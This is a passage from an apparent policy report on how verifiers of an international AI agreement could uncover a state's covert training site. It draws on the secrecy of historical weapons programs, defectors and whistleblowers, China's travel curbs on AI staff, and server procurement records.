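Counterintelligence officers are the most dangerous potential leakers because they know the names, weaknesses and movements of everyone else on the staff. Robert Hanssen worked in counterintelligence at the FBI and sold secrets to Moscow, on and off, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. At one point his superiors asked him to help look for a Soviet agent inside the bureau. An officer like him at a training site could hand over the whole staff list.

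Cameras and door alarms can do some of the guards' work. Each round-the-clock post the state cuts means five fewer people know the address.

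## Isolating the workforce

Even with few guards and cooks, the example site needs dozens of people who know where it is. The state will try to control whom they meet, what they learn and where they travel. Governments did this on a large scale in their nuclear weapons programs. They kept some secrets for decades, but isolation also slowed the work, and outsiders could see some of the methods.

### The tools

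Isolating the workforce starts with vetting. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes American investigators checking an applicant's criminal and financial records, interviewing friends and relatives, and sometimes using a polygraph. A standard check can take months or years, which is a problem for a site that runs for only one year. Vetting also turns away loyal people. Suppose that 4 of 400 candidates would leak, and that vetting flags three quarters of the leakers and a tenth of everyone else. It would flag 3 leakers and about 40 loyal candidates, and miss one leaker. The state would have to lose the 40 loyal candidates or overrule its investigators.

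Compartmentation means giving each worker only the information their task requires, so that any one person has less to reveal. A related rule requires two people to approve a sensitive action. The US National Security Agency adopted this rule for high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden's leaks.

Workers also need a cover story to tell their friends. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, asked a few of the staff to spread a rumor in Santa Fe's bars that the laboratory was building an electric rocket. By their account, nobody was interested. A dull story may work better, because people soon stop asking about it.

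A closed town keeps strangers away from the staff and makes outside contacts easier to watch. Los Alamos had a fence and armed guards, and all its mail went through one post office box in Santa Fe. Censors read the letters, and residents had to report contacts outside their normal circles. Phones and messaging apps make this control harder today, unless the state bans them in the town.

States use workers' families in two ways. At Los Alamos, wives and children moved in with the scientists, which reduced the number of letters home and made a long stay bearable. A state can also let an engineer travel abroad while the family stays behind, so that defecting would mean abandoning them, possibly to be punished.

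Some restrictions continue after a person leaves the job. Russian law lets the state refuse someone foreign travel for five years after their last access to top secret material, and a commission can extend this to ten. A one-year training run would be long over by then, but a former employee could still expose the breach.

### Three nuclear programs

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 129,000 people at its peak in 1944. About two thirds were builders, a slightly smaller share than at the example site. According to AI Frontiers, the FBI checked all the workers for criminal records and ties to rival governments, but the army sometimes needed people too much to act on what investigators found. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer over the objections of security officers because he thought nobody else could do the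 job. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes some of the project's security failures to its inability to be choosy about talent in wartime.

Compartmentation worked best in the factories. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a closed town of about 75,000 people, young women at control panels kept needles within a marked range. Most learned from the news in August 1945 that their machines had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Vice President Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight than about stopping spies, who passed some 10,000 pages to the Soviet Union.

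The Soviet Union built ten closed cities for its nuclear program, starting in the late 1940s. By the end of the Soviet period, about 700,000 people lived in them. The cities did not appear on public maps, and their names were misleading. Arzamas-16, where physicists designed the first Soviet bomb, was dozens of kilometers from the town of Arzamas. In the early years, many residents could not leave even for a holiday. Later, the government kept them content with better pay, housing and food than other Soviet citizens had.

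This system could hide even a disaster from the public. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals, and the authorities eventually evacuated more than 10,000 people. The government did not admit the cause until 1989. But an American U-2 spy plane photographed another closed city, Tomsk-7, in August 1957, about eight years after construction began there.

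China started building Factory 221, its first nuclear weapons design base, in 1958, on a high grassland in Qinghai province. It moved thousands of herders out of a zone of more than 1,000 square kilometers and called the place a mining area. The physicist Deng Jiaxian told his wife that he was being transferred but didn't tell her where or why, and the public first heard of his work 28 years later. His colleague Wang Ganchang, already known abroad, used a false name for 17 years. American satellites photographed the base in the 1960s, but China acknowledged it publicly only in 1995, eight years after closing it.

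| Program | Secret | Kept from | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The bomb and the purpose of the plants | The American public and most of Congress | About three years |
| Soviet closed cities | What the cities were for, and often that they existed | The Soviet public | About 40 years |
| Tomsk-7 | Its location and layout | American intelligence | At most eight years |
| Factory 221 | The base and its purpose | The Chinese public | More than 30 years |
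| Factory 221 | Its location | American intelligence | Less than ten years |

All three governments hid their sites from their own citizens for much longer than from foreign intelligence services. A verifier is in the position of a foreign intelligence service, so the shorter periods are the relevant ones. They are still long compared with a covert AI project, which needs about two years for construction and one for training. A site that stayed hidden for as long as Tomsk-7 could finish several models before it was discovered. These periods overstate how long a state could hide a site today, though, because commercial satellites now photograph most of the world every day, while the United States had to risk a pilot's life for a few pictures.

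### What isolation cost

Withholding information from a workforce can be dangerous. In 1944 Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited Oak Ridge and saw that workers were storing uranium solution without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Security rules had kept this risk from the people who designed and ran the plant. Oppenheimer sent the physicist Richard Feynman to explain the danger, and the engineers redesigned the storage.

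Feynman also saw secrecy slow the work down. At Los Alamos he supervised young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, they worked nights, invented improvements of their own, and finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. This is Feynman's own recollection, and learning the purpose of the work probably did not account for all of the gain, because the group had also gained experience and found faster ways to organize the work.

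Separate programs can also miss each other's results. The US Navy was developing its own method of enriching uranium, and for most of 1943 it exchanged little information with the army's project. Oppenheimer did not realize until spring 1944 that the navy's partly enriched uranium could feed the plants at Oak Ridge. Groves had a plant using the navy's method built within months, and regretted not starting earlier.

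Recruitment may be the greatest difficulty for an AI project that isolates its workforce. The Manhattan Project could appeal to patriotism during a world war and faced little competition for physicists. AI engineers have many well-paid alternatives, and Dean Ball, a policy researcher quoted by AI Frontiers, expects the best of them to join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota. An authoritarian state can order people to move, but that doesn't ensure they will have good ideas. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that measures against spying may backfire if they drive scientists out of conscientious projects, and that secrecy can make AI systems more opaque and therefore riskier.

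Money is a smaller problem. Paying 200 researchers an extra $500,000 each for a year of isolation would cost the state $100 million, or about 2 percent of the cost of the example site. Housing and schools would add to this, but a state that can buy 100,000 AI chips could also afford to build a small town.

### Dividing a training run

A state could divide some of the work on an AI model much as the army divided the work at Oak Ridge.

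| Work | What the state could withhold | What the workers would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning text and video | The site, the model's size and its purpose | Samples of the data and a quality target |
| Writing practice tasks and tests | The site, the model and the breach | Examples of the skills to teach |
| Rating answers | The site and who developed the model | The answers |
| Replacing server parts | The data, the model's design and its results | The hardware and its fault records |
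| Small design experiments | The location and size of the main run | Results from earlier experiments |
| Keeping the main run going | Perhaps the model's intended use | The code, hardware faults, data order and training results |
| Directing the project | Almost nothing | Everything |

The first three groups could work at an ordinary company and believe they were helping with a lawful product. An agreement that still allowed small models would make this easy to believe. Technicians would recognize the AI chips but would not need to see any of the training data.

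The engineers who keep the main run going are harder to isolate from one another. If the model's errors suddenly jump, the cause may be a batch of bad text, a failing chip, a programming mistake or an unlucky choice of settings. An engineer who can see only the hardware can't rule out the other causes. In the conversation with Sam Altman in April 2025, OpenAI's engineers recalled chasing several seemingly unrelated faults while training GPT-4.5. All of them came from one bug in a summing function of PyTorch, the widely used software for building neural networks. The bug appeared only occasionally, depending on the data. A team that knew only one of the symptoms would have been less likely to find the common cause.

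If separate compartments added one day to each of ten such searches, the example site would lose 2.7 percent of its year, equivalent to having 2,700 fewer chips. That loss is tolerable, but a wrong diagnosis that ruined a month of training would waste three times as much time.

Distributed-systems engineers, model designers and managers are the main staff who need a wide view. By the earlier staffing estimates, the example site would have 15 to 55 of them with 2025 methods, or 9 to 21 if AI did much of the work. Some could still work without knowing everything. For example, a model designer doesn't need to know the site's address if someone else carries the experiments there.

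Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. He would impose the strictest isolation only on the small groups that work directly on such models. This is meant to prevent theft, but a covert site also has to hide its existence, and a technician who can't copy the weights can still tell a verifier about the site.

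### Restrictions on AI staff since 2025

China is the clearest recent example of a state restricting its AI specialists. Its restrictions show which controls a government can impose on people who work for private companies. They do not indicate a covert training site, since no agreement bans one and the stated or reported aim is to keep technology and talent from leaving.

| Date | Measure | Status |
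|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Advice to leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States | Press report |
| April 2026 | Ban on Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore | Confirmed |
| By May 2026 | Two Manus co-founders unable to leave China during the review of the purchase | Press report |
| May 2026 | Official approval for foreign trips by some AI staff at private firms | Press report |
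| September 15, 2026 | Exit bans for some violations of technology export rules | Confirmed, in force |
| September 2026 | Official approval for foreign trips by some executives' spouses and children | Press report |
| October 2026 | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Confirmed as a proposal |

Bloomberg made the approval requirement public in an article carried by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the requirement covered some founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and senior managers of state firms, but not usually by the staff of private firms. Some AI engineers previously had to report their trips but did not need permission. The authorities now decide whom to restrict based on people's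 importance to the country as well as their rank or employer.

Neither the ministry nor the two companies responded to Bloomberg, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026). Particle's *China Broadens Travel Controls for Top AI Staff at Private Firms* mentions earlier cases of DeepSeek staff surrendering their passports, but Particle compiles other outlets' news, so this is only a lead. The evidence for the Manus travel ban is reporting by the Financial Times. The Meta deal certainly ended, and by August Manus was resuming independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

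In late September, Bloomberg reported that the controls now covered some families. According to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips, though it is unclear whether this applies to the families of everyone on the list. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) adds that the government plans to lengthen the list over time. Both articles draw on the same Bloomberg report, so neither independently confirms the other.

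The regulation that took effect on September 15 is public, and it is narrower than the restrictions described in these reports. Under Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other departments may stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) stress that a person's job or employer is not enough without a violation. The regulation also creates no general system of exit permits, so the reported approvals must have another basis. An employer that keeps its staff's passports also acts under different rules from a border officer who enforces an exit ban.

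Article 6 may matter more to a verifier. It normally requires the authorities to give a banned person written reasons, but not if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher might therefore learn of a ban only at the airport, and an outside observer might never learn of it. By November 6, the Japanese firm TIMEWELL (2026) had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the technology ban.

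The ban could reach more people if China adopts its October proposal. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the proposed controls would cover transferring large language models, AI agents and computing clusters abroad, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app. An engineer who helped install a controlled model on a foreign server without a license might have committed the kind of violation Article 4 requires.

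### Isolation as evidence

Isolation is hard to hide. In March 1944 a Cleveland Press columnist wrote about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico after hearing about Los Alamos on vacation. He named Oppenheimer as its head but guessed wrongly at the work. The fence and guards had drawn attention to a place that would otherwise have looked like a remote boarding school. A new closed zone would stand out today for the same reason, especially if it had a large power supply and the government had just signed an agreement. A state can avoid this by putting the site inside a military zone that has been closed for decades.

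Travel bans show up in conference programs, where regular speakers stop appearing or speak only by video. This evidence is less useful to a verifier if the state also restricts many people outside the project. Suppose a country has 1,000 leading AI specialists, of whom 100 work on a covert project and can't travel. If the state also restricts 5 percent of the other 900, 69 percent of the 145 restricted specialists work on the project. The likelihood ratio is 20, because a project member is 20 times as likely as another specialist to face a ban. If the state restricts all 1,000, the ratio falls to 1 and a verifier can't use the bans to tell who works on the project.

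A selective list like the one Bloomberg describes falls between these cases. It gives officials an innocent explanation for barring any particular engineer from travel, but a verifier who obtained the list could still look for patterns. The sudden addition of 40 people who had all run large clusters would deserve attention, as would new travel limits on their families. If the restrictions were in place before the country joined an agreement, they would be part of the baseline, and only changes to them would be very informative.

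Restricting everyone hurts a country that wants a strong AI industry. According to Bloomberg's article, the Chinese curbs could make it harder for firms to recruit and keep staff, and might push ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to restrict. Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, argues in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that barriers to movement mainly stop the exchange of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by working together. A covert project needs that skill as much as any other AI project, particularly for running large clusters.

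A broad restriction also attracts notice. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced the new rules without mentioning the technology ban, but readers found it in the published text. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes a Beijing resident whose social media had filled with warnings about September 15. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving* (2026) reports that the country's internet regulator then had to assure the public that the rules were not aimed at ordinary travelers. A state that barred all its AI specialists from leaving would hide the members of a covert project among them, but foreign governments would know about the ban within days and ask what it was for.

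## How spies, defectors and whistleblowers expose secret programs

Isolation makes it harder for workers to talk to outsiders, but secret weapons programs have often been discovered because somebody talked anyway. The way the information gets out affects how much a verifier can learn from it and how the verifier can check it.

A recruited agent stays in the job and secretly reports to a foreign intelligence service. A defector leaves the country and then tells what they know. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing to an official body or a journalist and may hope to keep the job. A careless talker reveals something by accident. An interviewee answers an inspector's questions and can give the secret away by contradicting what other people have said.

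| Source | Usual motive | Access | Route out | How to check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited agent | Conviction, money, resentment or blackmail | Current, and it continues | A courier or hidden communications | Compare with a second agent who doesn't know the first |
| Defector | Disillusion or fear | Wide if senior, but it ends on leaving | A trip abroad | Confirm the person's identity and career, then question them for months |
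| Whistleblower | Conscience, sometimes a reward | Whatever the job allows | A reporting office or a journalist | Photographs, documents, an inspection |
| Careless talker | None | Often only fragments | Friends, colleagues, social media | Match the fragments with other evidence |
| Interviewee | Often none, because the employer sent them | Their own work | The interview itself | Put the same questions to others separately |

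### Five cases

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, started passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941 and continued after he joined the American bomb project. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, he acted from political conviction, and his sister in the United States sometimes helped him reach his courier. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist on the same project, volunteered to spy for Soviet intelligence in 1944 because he did not want other countries to be able to blackmail the Soviet Union with the bomb. Both men passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Getting it from two sources helped convince Moscow that American counterintelligence had not planted it.

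British and American investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, when they decrypted Soviet cables and matched details about an agent to his movements. He could pass on information so early because he was already a Soviet source when he joined the American project. Similarly, an intelligence service that has a source among a country's cluster engineers before an agreement takes effect could learn of a secret site during construction, if the state happens to pick that engineer to work on it. Baker and colleagues would leave running sources to national intelligence services, which have decades of experience and, they note, have often told the International Atomic Energy Agency about violations.

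Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Dimona, the nuclear center that Israel started building in the Negev desert in about 1958. American spy planes soon found the site, and newspapers reported it in 1960, but Israel said the reactor was for peaceful research. Vanunu secretly photographed the underground plant where he worked, which separated plutonium. He lost his job in 1985 and took about 60 pictures to the Sunday Times in London. After having nuclear scientists question him and examine the pictures, the newspaper reported in October 1986 that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most experts had assumed. By then Israeli agents had lured him to Rome and abducted him. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

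A technician at a covert training site could bring similar proof by photographing the serial numbers of a few servers. The manufacturer could then look up who had bought them.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and, at about the same time, started a new secret program to develop them with genetic engineering. Part of it operated under Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organization. In autumn 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who headed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. Zilinskas's *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (2006) reports that British intelligence confirmed his identity within hours, flew him to England and questioned him for several years. In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, one of his debriefers recalls that Britain already knew "quite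 a lot of the bones" of the program but little about the weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Pasechnik revealed the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. He told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities, and that the whole program had involved more than 60,000 people (Alibek, 1999, *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*). His account matched Pasechnik's, as The Independent notes, although both men had worked for the same organization.

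Pasechnik's information did not stop the program quickly. The American and British ambassadors protested in Moscow in April 1990, and a joint team visited four sites in January 1991. Davis remembers a test chamber with a heavily dented steel door, which his hosts said workmen had hammered to make it fit. Alibek later confirmed that the program was still running during the visit and that the Soviets had covered up the evidence as best they could. Russia banned the work only in 1992, more than two years after Pasechnik defected. A covert AI project could finish a training run in half that time.

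Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein, had run Iraq's weapons programs before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. By then, United Nations inspectors had been working in Iraq for four years. That July, Iraq had admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. Within two weeks of Kamel's defection, the government led the inspectors to hundreds of crates of documents on a chicken farm and blamed him for hiding them. According to PBS, the inspectors realized they had missed far more than they had suspected. Iraq also disclosed an abandoned crash program to build a nuclear bomb (Asia Times, 2003).

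UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records the inspectors' interview with Kamel on the evening of August 22, two days after they received the crates. Iraq had given up the documents because it expected him to talk. In early 1996 he went home after pleas from his family and assurances from Baghdad, and the regime killed him.

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. American intelligence agencies probably already knew about it. The group called the site a fuel factory, but independent analysts who found it in satellite images concluded that Iran meant to enrich uranium there. International inspectors confirmed this in February 2003.

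| Program | People | Human source | Time from start to disclosure | What outsiders already knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | 129,000 at the peak | Fuchs, Hall and others | Almost none | That physicists had stopped publishing on fission |
| Israeli nuclear weapons | About 2,700 at Dimona | Vanunu, 1986 | About 28 years | The location of the reactor |
| Soviet biological weapons | Over 60,000 | Pasechnik, 1989 | About 17 years | Strong suspicions, few details |
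| Iraqi biological weapons | Unclear | Kamel, 1995 | About 10 years | That Iraq had produced biological agents |
| Iranian uranium enrichment | Unclear | An exile group, 2002 | About 17 years for the program, two for Natanz | Probably the site |

Only the atomic spies and the Iranian exiles reported a site within the three years that the example site would need. In most of the cases, outsiders already suspected a program or knew of a building, and the human source told them its purpose and scale. Such a source would help a verifier who has found an unexplained building in satellite images and needs to know what is inside.

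### What human sources missed or invented

More than 60,000 people worked on the Soviet biological program, yet about 17 years passed before a senior member defected. One reason is that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the purpose of their work. Zilinskas describes a system of cover stories, which the Soviets called legends, that gave every secret activity a peaceful or defensive explanation. If a local official asked about a Biopreparat institute, the staff said it did defensive research and was therefore secret.

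The Ministry of Defense ran the larger part of the Soviet biological weapons program, and nobody from the ministry has spoken truthfully about it. Some information has come out through careless talk. According to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), military scientists told Biopreparat colleagues about secret plans while working or relaxing with them, and those colleagues later talked to researchers.

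Iraq also hid more of its nuclear program than outsiders expected. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research center and reported nothing wrong. When the American-led coalition began bombing, its target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than 20. An Iraqi engineer who defected that year told inspectors about uranium enrichment equipment that foreign intelligence had missed, even though thousands of people worked in the program.

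That failure, and the documents from the chicken farm, made Western agencies more willing to believe the worst about Iraq. In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid al-Janabi, asked for asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. The Germans passed about 100 reports from him to the Americans, who knew him by the code name Curveball and did not question him themselves until 2004. In February 2003, six weeks before the invasion, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented al-Janabi's claims to the United Nations. The trucks did not exist, and al-Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

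The Americans could have caught the lie, because al-Janabi had described trucks driving into a building at a place where satellite images showed a wall. Analysts explained the wall away as a temporary structure that Iraq had put up to deceive them.

The same agencies gave too little weight to a statement that was essentially true. Kamel had told the inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the Gulf War. Newsweek reported this only in 2003, and according to Democracy Now!, a CIA spokesman called the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". A verifier therefore needs to test claims that a program has ended as seriously as claims that one exists.

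A source that was right once can still be wrong the next time. In 2015 the exile group that had named Natanz announced a secret enrichment site near Tehran, but the photograph it showed of a heavy door came from the website of an Iranian company that sold safes.

Claims about a covert training site are easier to check if they include an address. Suppose a verifier receives 200 tips in a year and two are true. If comparing the tips with satellite images and power records rules out 95 percent of the false ones and neither of the true ones, about 12 places remain to inspect. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows 20 inspections a year at suspected sites in any one country, so the verifier could visit all of them. But if a site is well disguised, the verifier might reject a true tip at the first check.

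### A whistleblower program for AI

Baker and colleagues propose a formal program that would let workers report a violation without having to flee. The program must first give them a safe way to communicate. A state can film its employees and tamper with their computers, and ordinary secure messaging doesn't protect against either. The employer would therefore have to send relevant staff regularly to a nearby office that the verifier controls. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that a whistleblower would not stand out by staying longer.

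During a visit, employees could read what their employer had declared about their work. Representatives of both sides would supervise the computer they used but would not see the screen. Employees might not know that a project was illegal but could notice, for example, that it had used more chips than declared.

To protect the employer's secrets, both sides would agree in advance on a narrow set of questions and on what employees may disclose. Employees could describe a violation and say where to look, but could not hand over a model, data or code. The employer could later ask its staff whether the verifier had pressed them for anything else.

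Baker and colleagues also suggest paying whistleblowers. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from a tip and reported awarding about $600 million in 2023. The verifier could discourage false accusations by paying only for claims it had confirmed independently.

Half-hour visits from 5,000 technical staff four times a year would occupy only about six full-time interviewers. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have around 100,000 employees each, so Baker and colleagues would limit visits mainly to the most relevant people at those companies.

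A state has to take the engineers and equipment for a secret site from somewhere. The engineers' former colleagues might report that they had gone, as might employees in procurement, finance or at a supplier. The state would not send the site's staff to the verifier's office. It could leave people off the list of relevant staff or send impostors in their place. The verifier could compare the list with publications and social media, and test whether visitors knew what their jobs required. The impostors could also report the deception.

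Interviews can help even if nobody wants to report anything. If a company says three engineers are on a long assignment elsewhere, the verifier can interview their colleagues separately, asking who has taken over the engineers' work and when each colleague last spoke to them. People who have rehearsed a story often disagree about details they did not think to rehearse. Honest people misremember too, so a single contradiction justifies more questions rather than an accusation.

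Hesitation can also be informative. When Davis's team asked about smallpox at a Soviet virus institute in 1991, their hosts kept them in a room for about an hour and made phone calls around the site. Davis assumes they were asking their superiors how to answer. Better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

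### Whistleblowers whose families are at risk

The program depends on workers believing that the state will not identify them or cannot take revenge. Anonymity protects them better when more people know the same thing. If a tip contains only the example site's address, any of 1,300 to 4,100 workers could have sent it, but if it describes the results of the training run, the state may have only about 20 people to question. A verifier can protect the source by keeping such details secret, or by waiting until a satellite image could also explain the discovery. Britain kept Pasechnik's name out of the press for more than three years, until his first interview, with The Spectator (1993).

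Article X of the draft treaty protects employees, officials, contractors and suppliers who report violations in good faith, along with their family members and close associates. It bans retaliation, including dismissal, imprisonment and restrictions on movement, and cancels any secrecy contract that would prevent such a report. The parties must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them safe-conduct documents and help them travel. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear inspection system has no comparable protection. They leave payment to whistleblowers optional because it could look like paying citizens to defect.

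A state that has broken the treaty by building a secret site may also break its ban on retaliating against whistleblowers. It can arrest a whistleblower's brother for tax fraud, and a safe-conduct document won't help relatives who are already in custody. Asylum is most useful to people who can get their whole family abroad before they report, and a state can prevent that by keeping the family in the country. But the ban gives the other parties a violation that may be easier to prove than the site itself. If an engineer's relatives disappear after a tip, foreign diplomats can demand to see them.

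The draft treaty also shortens the time between a tip and a visit. The inspected country must grant access within 24 hours, and until then other parties may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. The Soviet Union had nine months between the ambassadors' protest and the visits of January 1991. No state could clear out 12,500 servers in a day unnoticed. But the treaty's executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block an inspection of its own site.

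### Whether AI staff are more likely to talk

Scher and colleagues expect that some workers at a covert training site might report the site because they fear the technology itself. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the companies should stop training new models, and several fear that executives will put profit before safety.

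Others have spoken publicly. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described experts quitting in protest in February. In September a departing Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, wrote that his employer and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Fortune (2026). A day earlier, Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher, Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If the same is true at a secret site, the people who know the most about it would have the strongest reason to report it.

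These employees were criticizing lawful work in a country with a free press, and most risked little more than their careers. An employee who reported a covert site could go to prison, but would also know that governments had agreed to ban the work as too dangerous, which might make the decision to report it easier. Fear of a weapon led at least one Soviet scientist to defect. According to the online biography *Vladimir Pasechnik*, he told his British handlers that thinking about the work kept him awake. He started planning his defection in 1988 but had to wait for a trip abroad.

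Tens of thousands of his colleagues stayed. Alibek was still helping to run the program during the inspections of 1991. He believed the United States had a secret program too, until he toured American sites that December and found none. A state could tell its AI engineers that its rivals were cheating, and some engineers might then see their own project as the safer one. Marks said AI companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

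A covert project could also choose its staff more carefully than a large company can, especially if AI let it get by with only a few dozen researchers and engineers. The state could exclude anyone who had voiced doubts, pay the rest well and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that rewards and protection might not be enough to persuade a member of such a small, loyal group to come forward.

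A verifier can also offer money. A $20 million reward and a new home for the employee's family would cost less than half a percent of what the state had spent on the site. But employees under constant watch may have no safe way to accept. Fear of the technology is therefore likely to matter most during recruitment, because a verifier can still reach a worried engineer who turns down the job.

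## Money and procurement records

Even if nobody will talk, a verifier can look for invoices, loan contracts and customs papers. Sellers, banks and governments keep these records for years, so the verifier can search them long after a purchase.

### What the site costs

Loan records from China suggest what a buyer restricted by American export controls pays for servers. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions eight-chip servers with declared values of up to $450,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia cloud partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* puts another company's purchase at $92 million, or about $307,000 per server.

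The table applies these prices to the example site's 12,500 servers. It adds 11 percent for networking, the ratio in the records that Reuters examined. The building estimate is a third of the total from Epoch AI's cost model. Electricity costs 5 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Researchers cost $500,000 to $1.5 million each per year, including any bonus for isolation, and other permanent staff cost $100,000 each.

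| Item | Low, $ million | High, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 3,800 | 5,600 |
| Networking | 400 | 600 |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Electricity for a year | 60 | 140 |
| Permanent staff for a year | 20 | 320 |
| Spare chips | 50 | 50 |
| Total | about 6,000 | about 8,700 |

This is more than the earlier estimate of $5 billion to $6 billion, mainly because of the Chinese server prices. Those prices are uncertain because a borrower has a reason to overstate the value of collateral, and the $450,000 figure comes from a 2024 lease. Prices in China have risen since then. The Next Web (2026) traces the surge to the March 2026 arrest of a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, on smuggling charges.

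The project would cost $2 billion to $3 billion a year over two years of construction and one of training. Large states can hide that much. The United States disclosed about $106 billion of intelligence spending for fiscal year 2024 but not what most of it paid for. Russia classifies roughly 30 percent of its federal budget, which is well over $100 billion a year. The Pentagon estimated China's real military spending in 2024 at $330 billion to $450 billion, compared with an official budget of about $230 billion. The gap between the low and high estimates is $120 billion, at least 13 times the example site's total cost.

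Even a government's own overseers can miss such a sum. In 1996 it emerged that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had built up about $4 billion in unspent money (around $8 billion today) without Congress realizing how much there was.

A smaller state would find the cost much harder to hide. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, estimates that Iran's entire military spending in 2024 was about $8 billion. A project of this size would force cuts elsewhere, and many officials would know about them.

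### The records of one purchase

Suppose a ministry wants 500 foreign servers, 4% of what the site needs, and its country can't legally import them. They would cost $150 million to $225 million. A state company invites offers or approaches a trader. The trader uses a front company in a third country, which orders the servers and tells the manufacturer that they will stay in that country. A bank or leasing firm advances the money. The servers are shipped to the third country and then to the real customer, and technicians install them there.

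| Step | What the record contains | Who holds it | Whether a foreign verifier could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender or investment filing | Type and number of chips, planned location | Procurement offices, local governments | Often, unless the state stops publishing |
| Front company | Directors, shareholders, address | Company registries | Usually, but the real owner may be missing |
| Loan or lease | Serial numbers, value, location | Lenders, collateral registries | Sometimes, depending on the country |
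| Payment | Payer, recipient, amount | Banks at both ends and any in between | With help from one of the banks' governments |
| Shipping | Sender, recipient, weight, description | Carriers, freight forwarders, trade-data firms | Often, where customs authorities release the data |
| Customs declaration | Importer, declared type and value | Customs authorities in both countries | With help from either country |
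| Installation | Delivery notes, test results | Installers, the site's operator | Rarely, except through an employee |
| Warranty | Serial number, maker, sometimes the buyer | The manufacturer | The maker often, the buyer only with the manufacturer's help |

Tenders can be detailed. 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes plans that Bloomberg found in Chinese tenders, investment documents and filings. About 80,500 of the chips were meant for a single state-owned data center in Xinjiang, which would make that data center four fifths the size of the example site. The documents don't show that anyone obtained the chips, and the companies weren't trying to hide their plans from the public.

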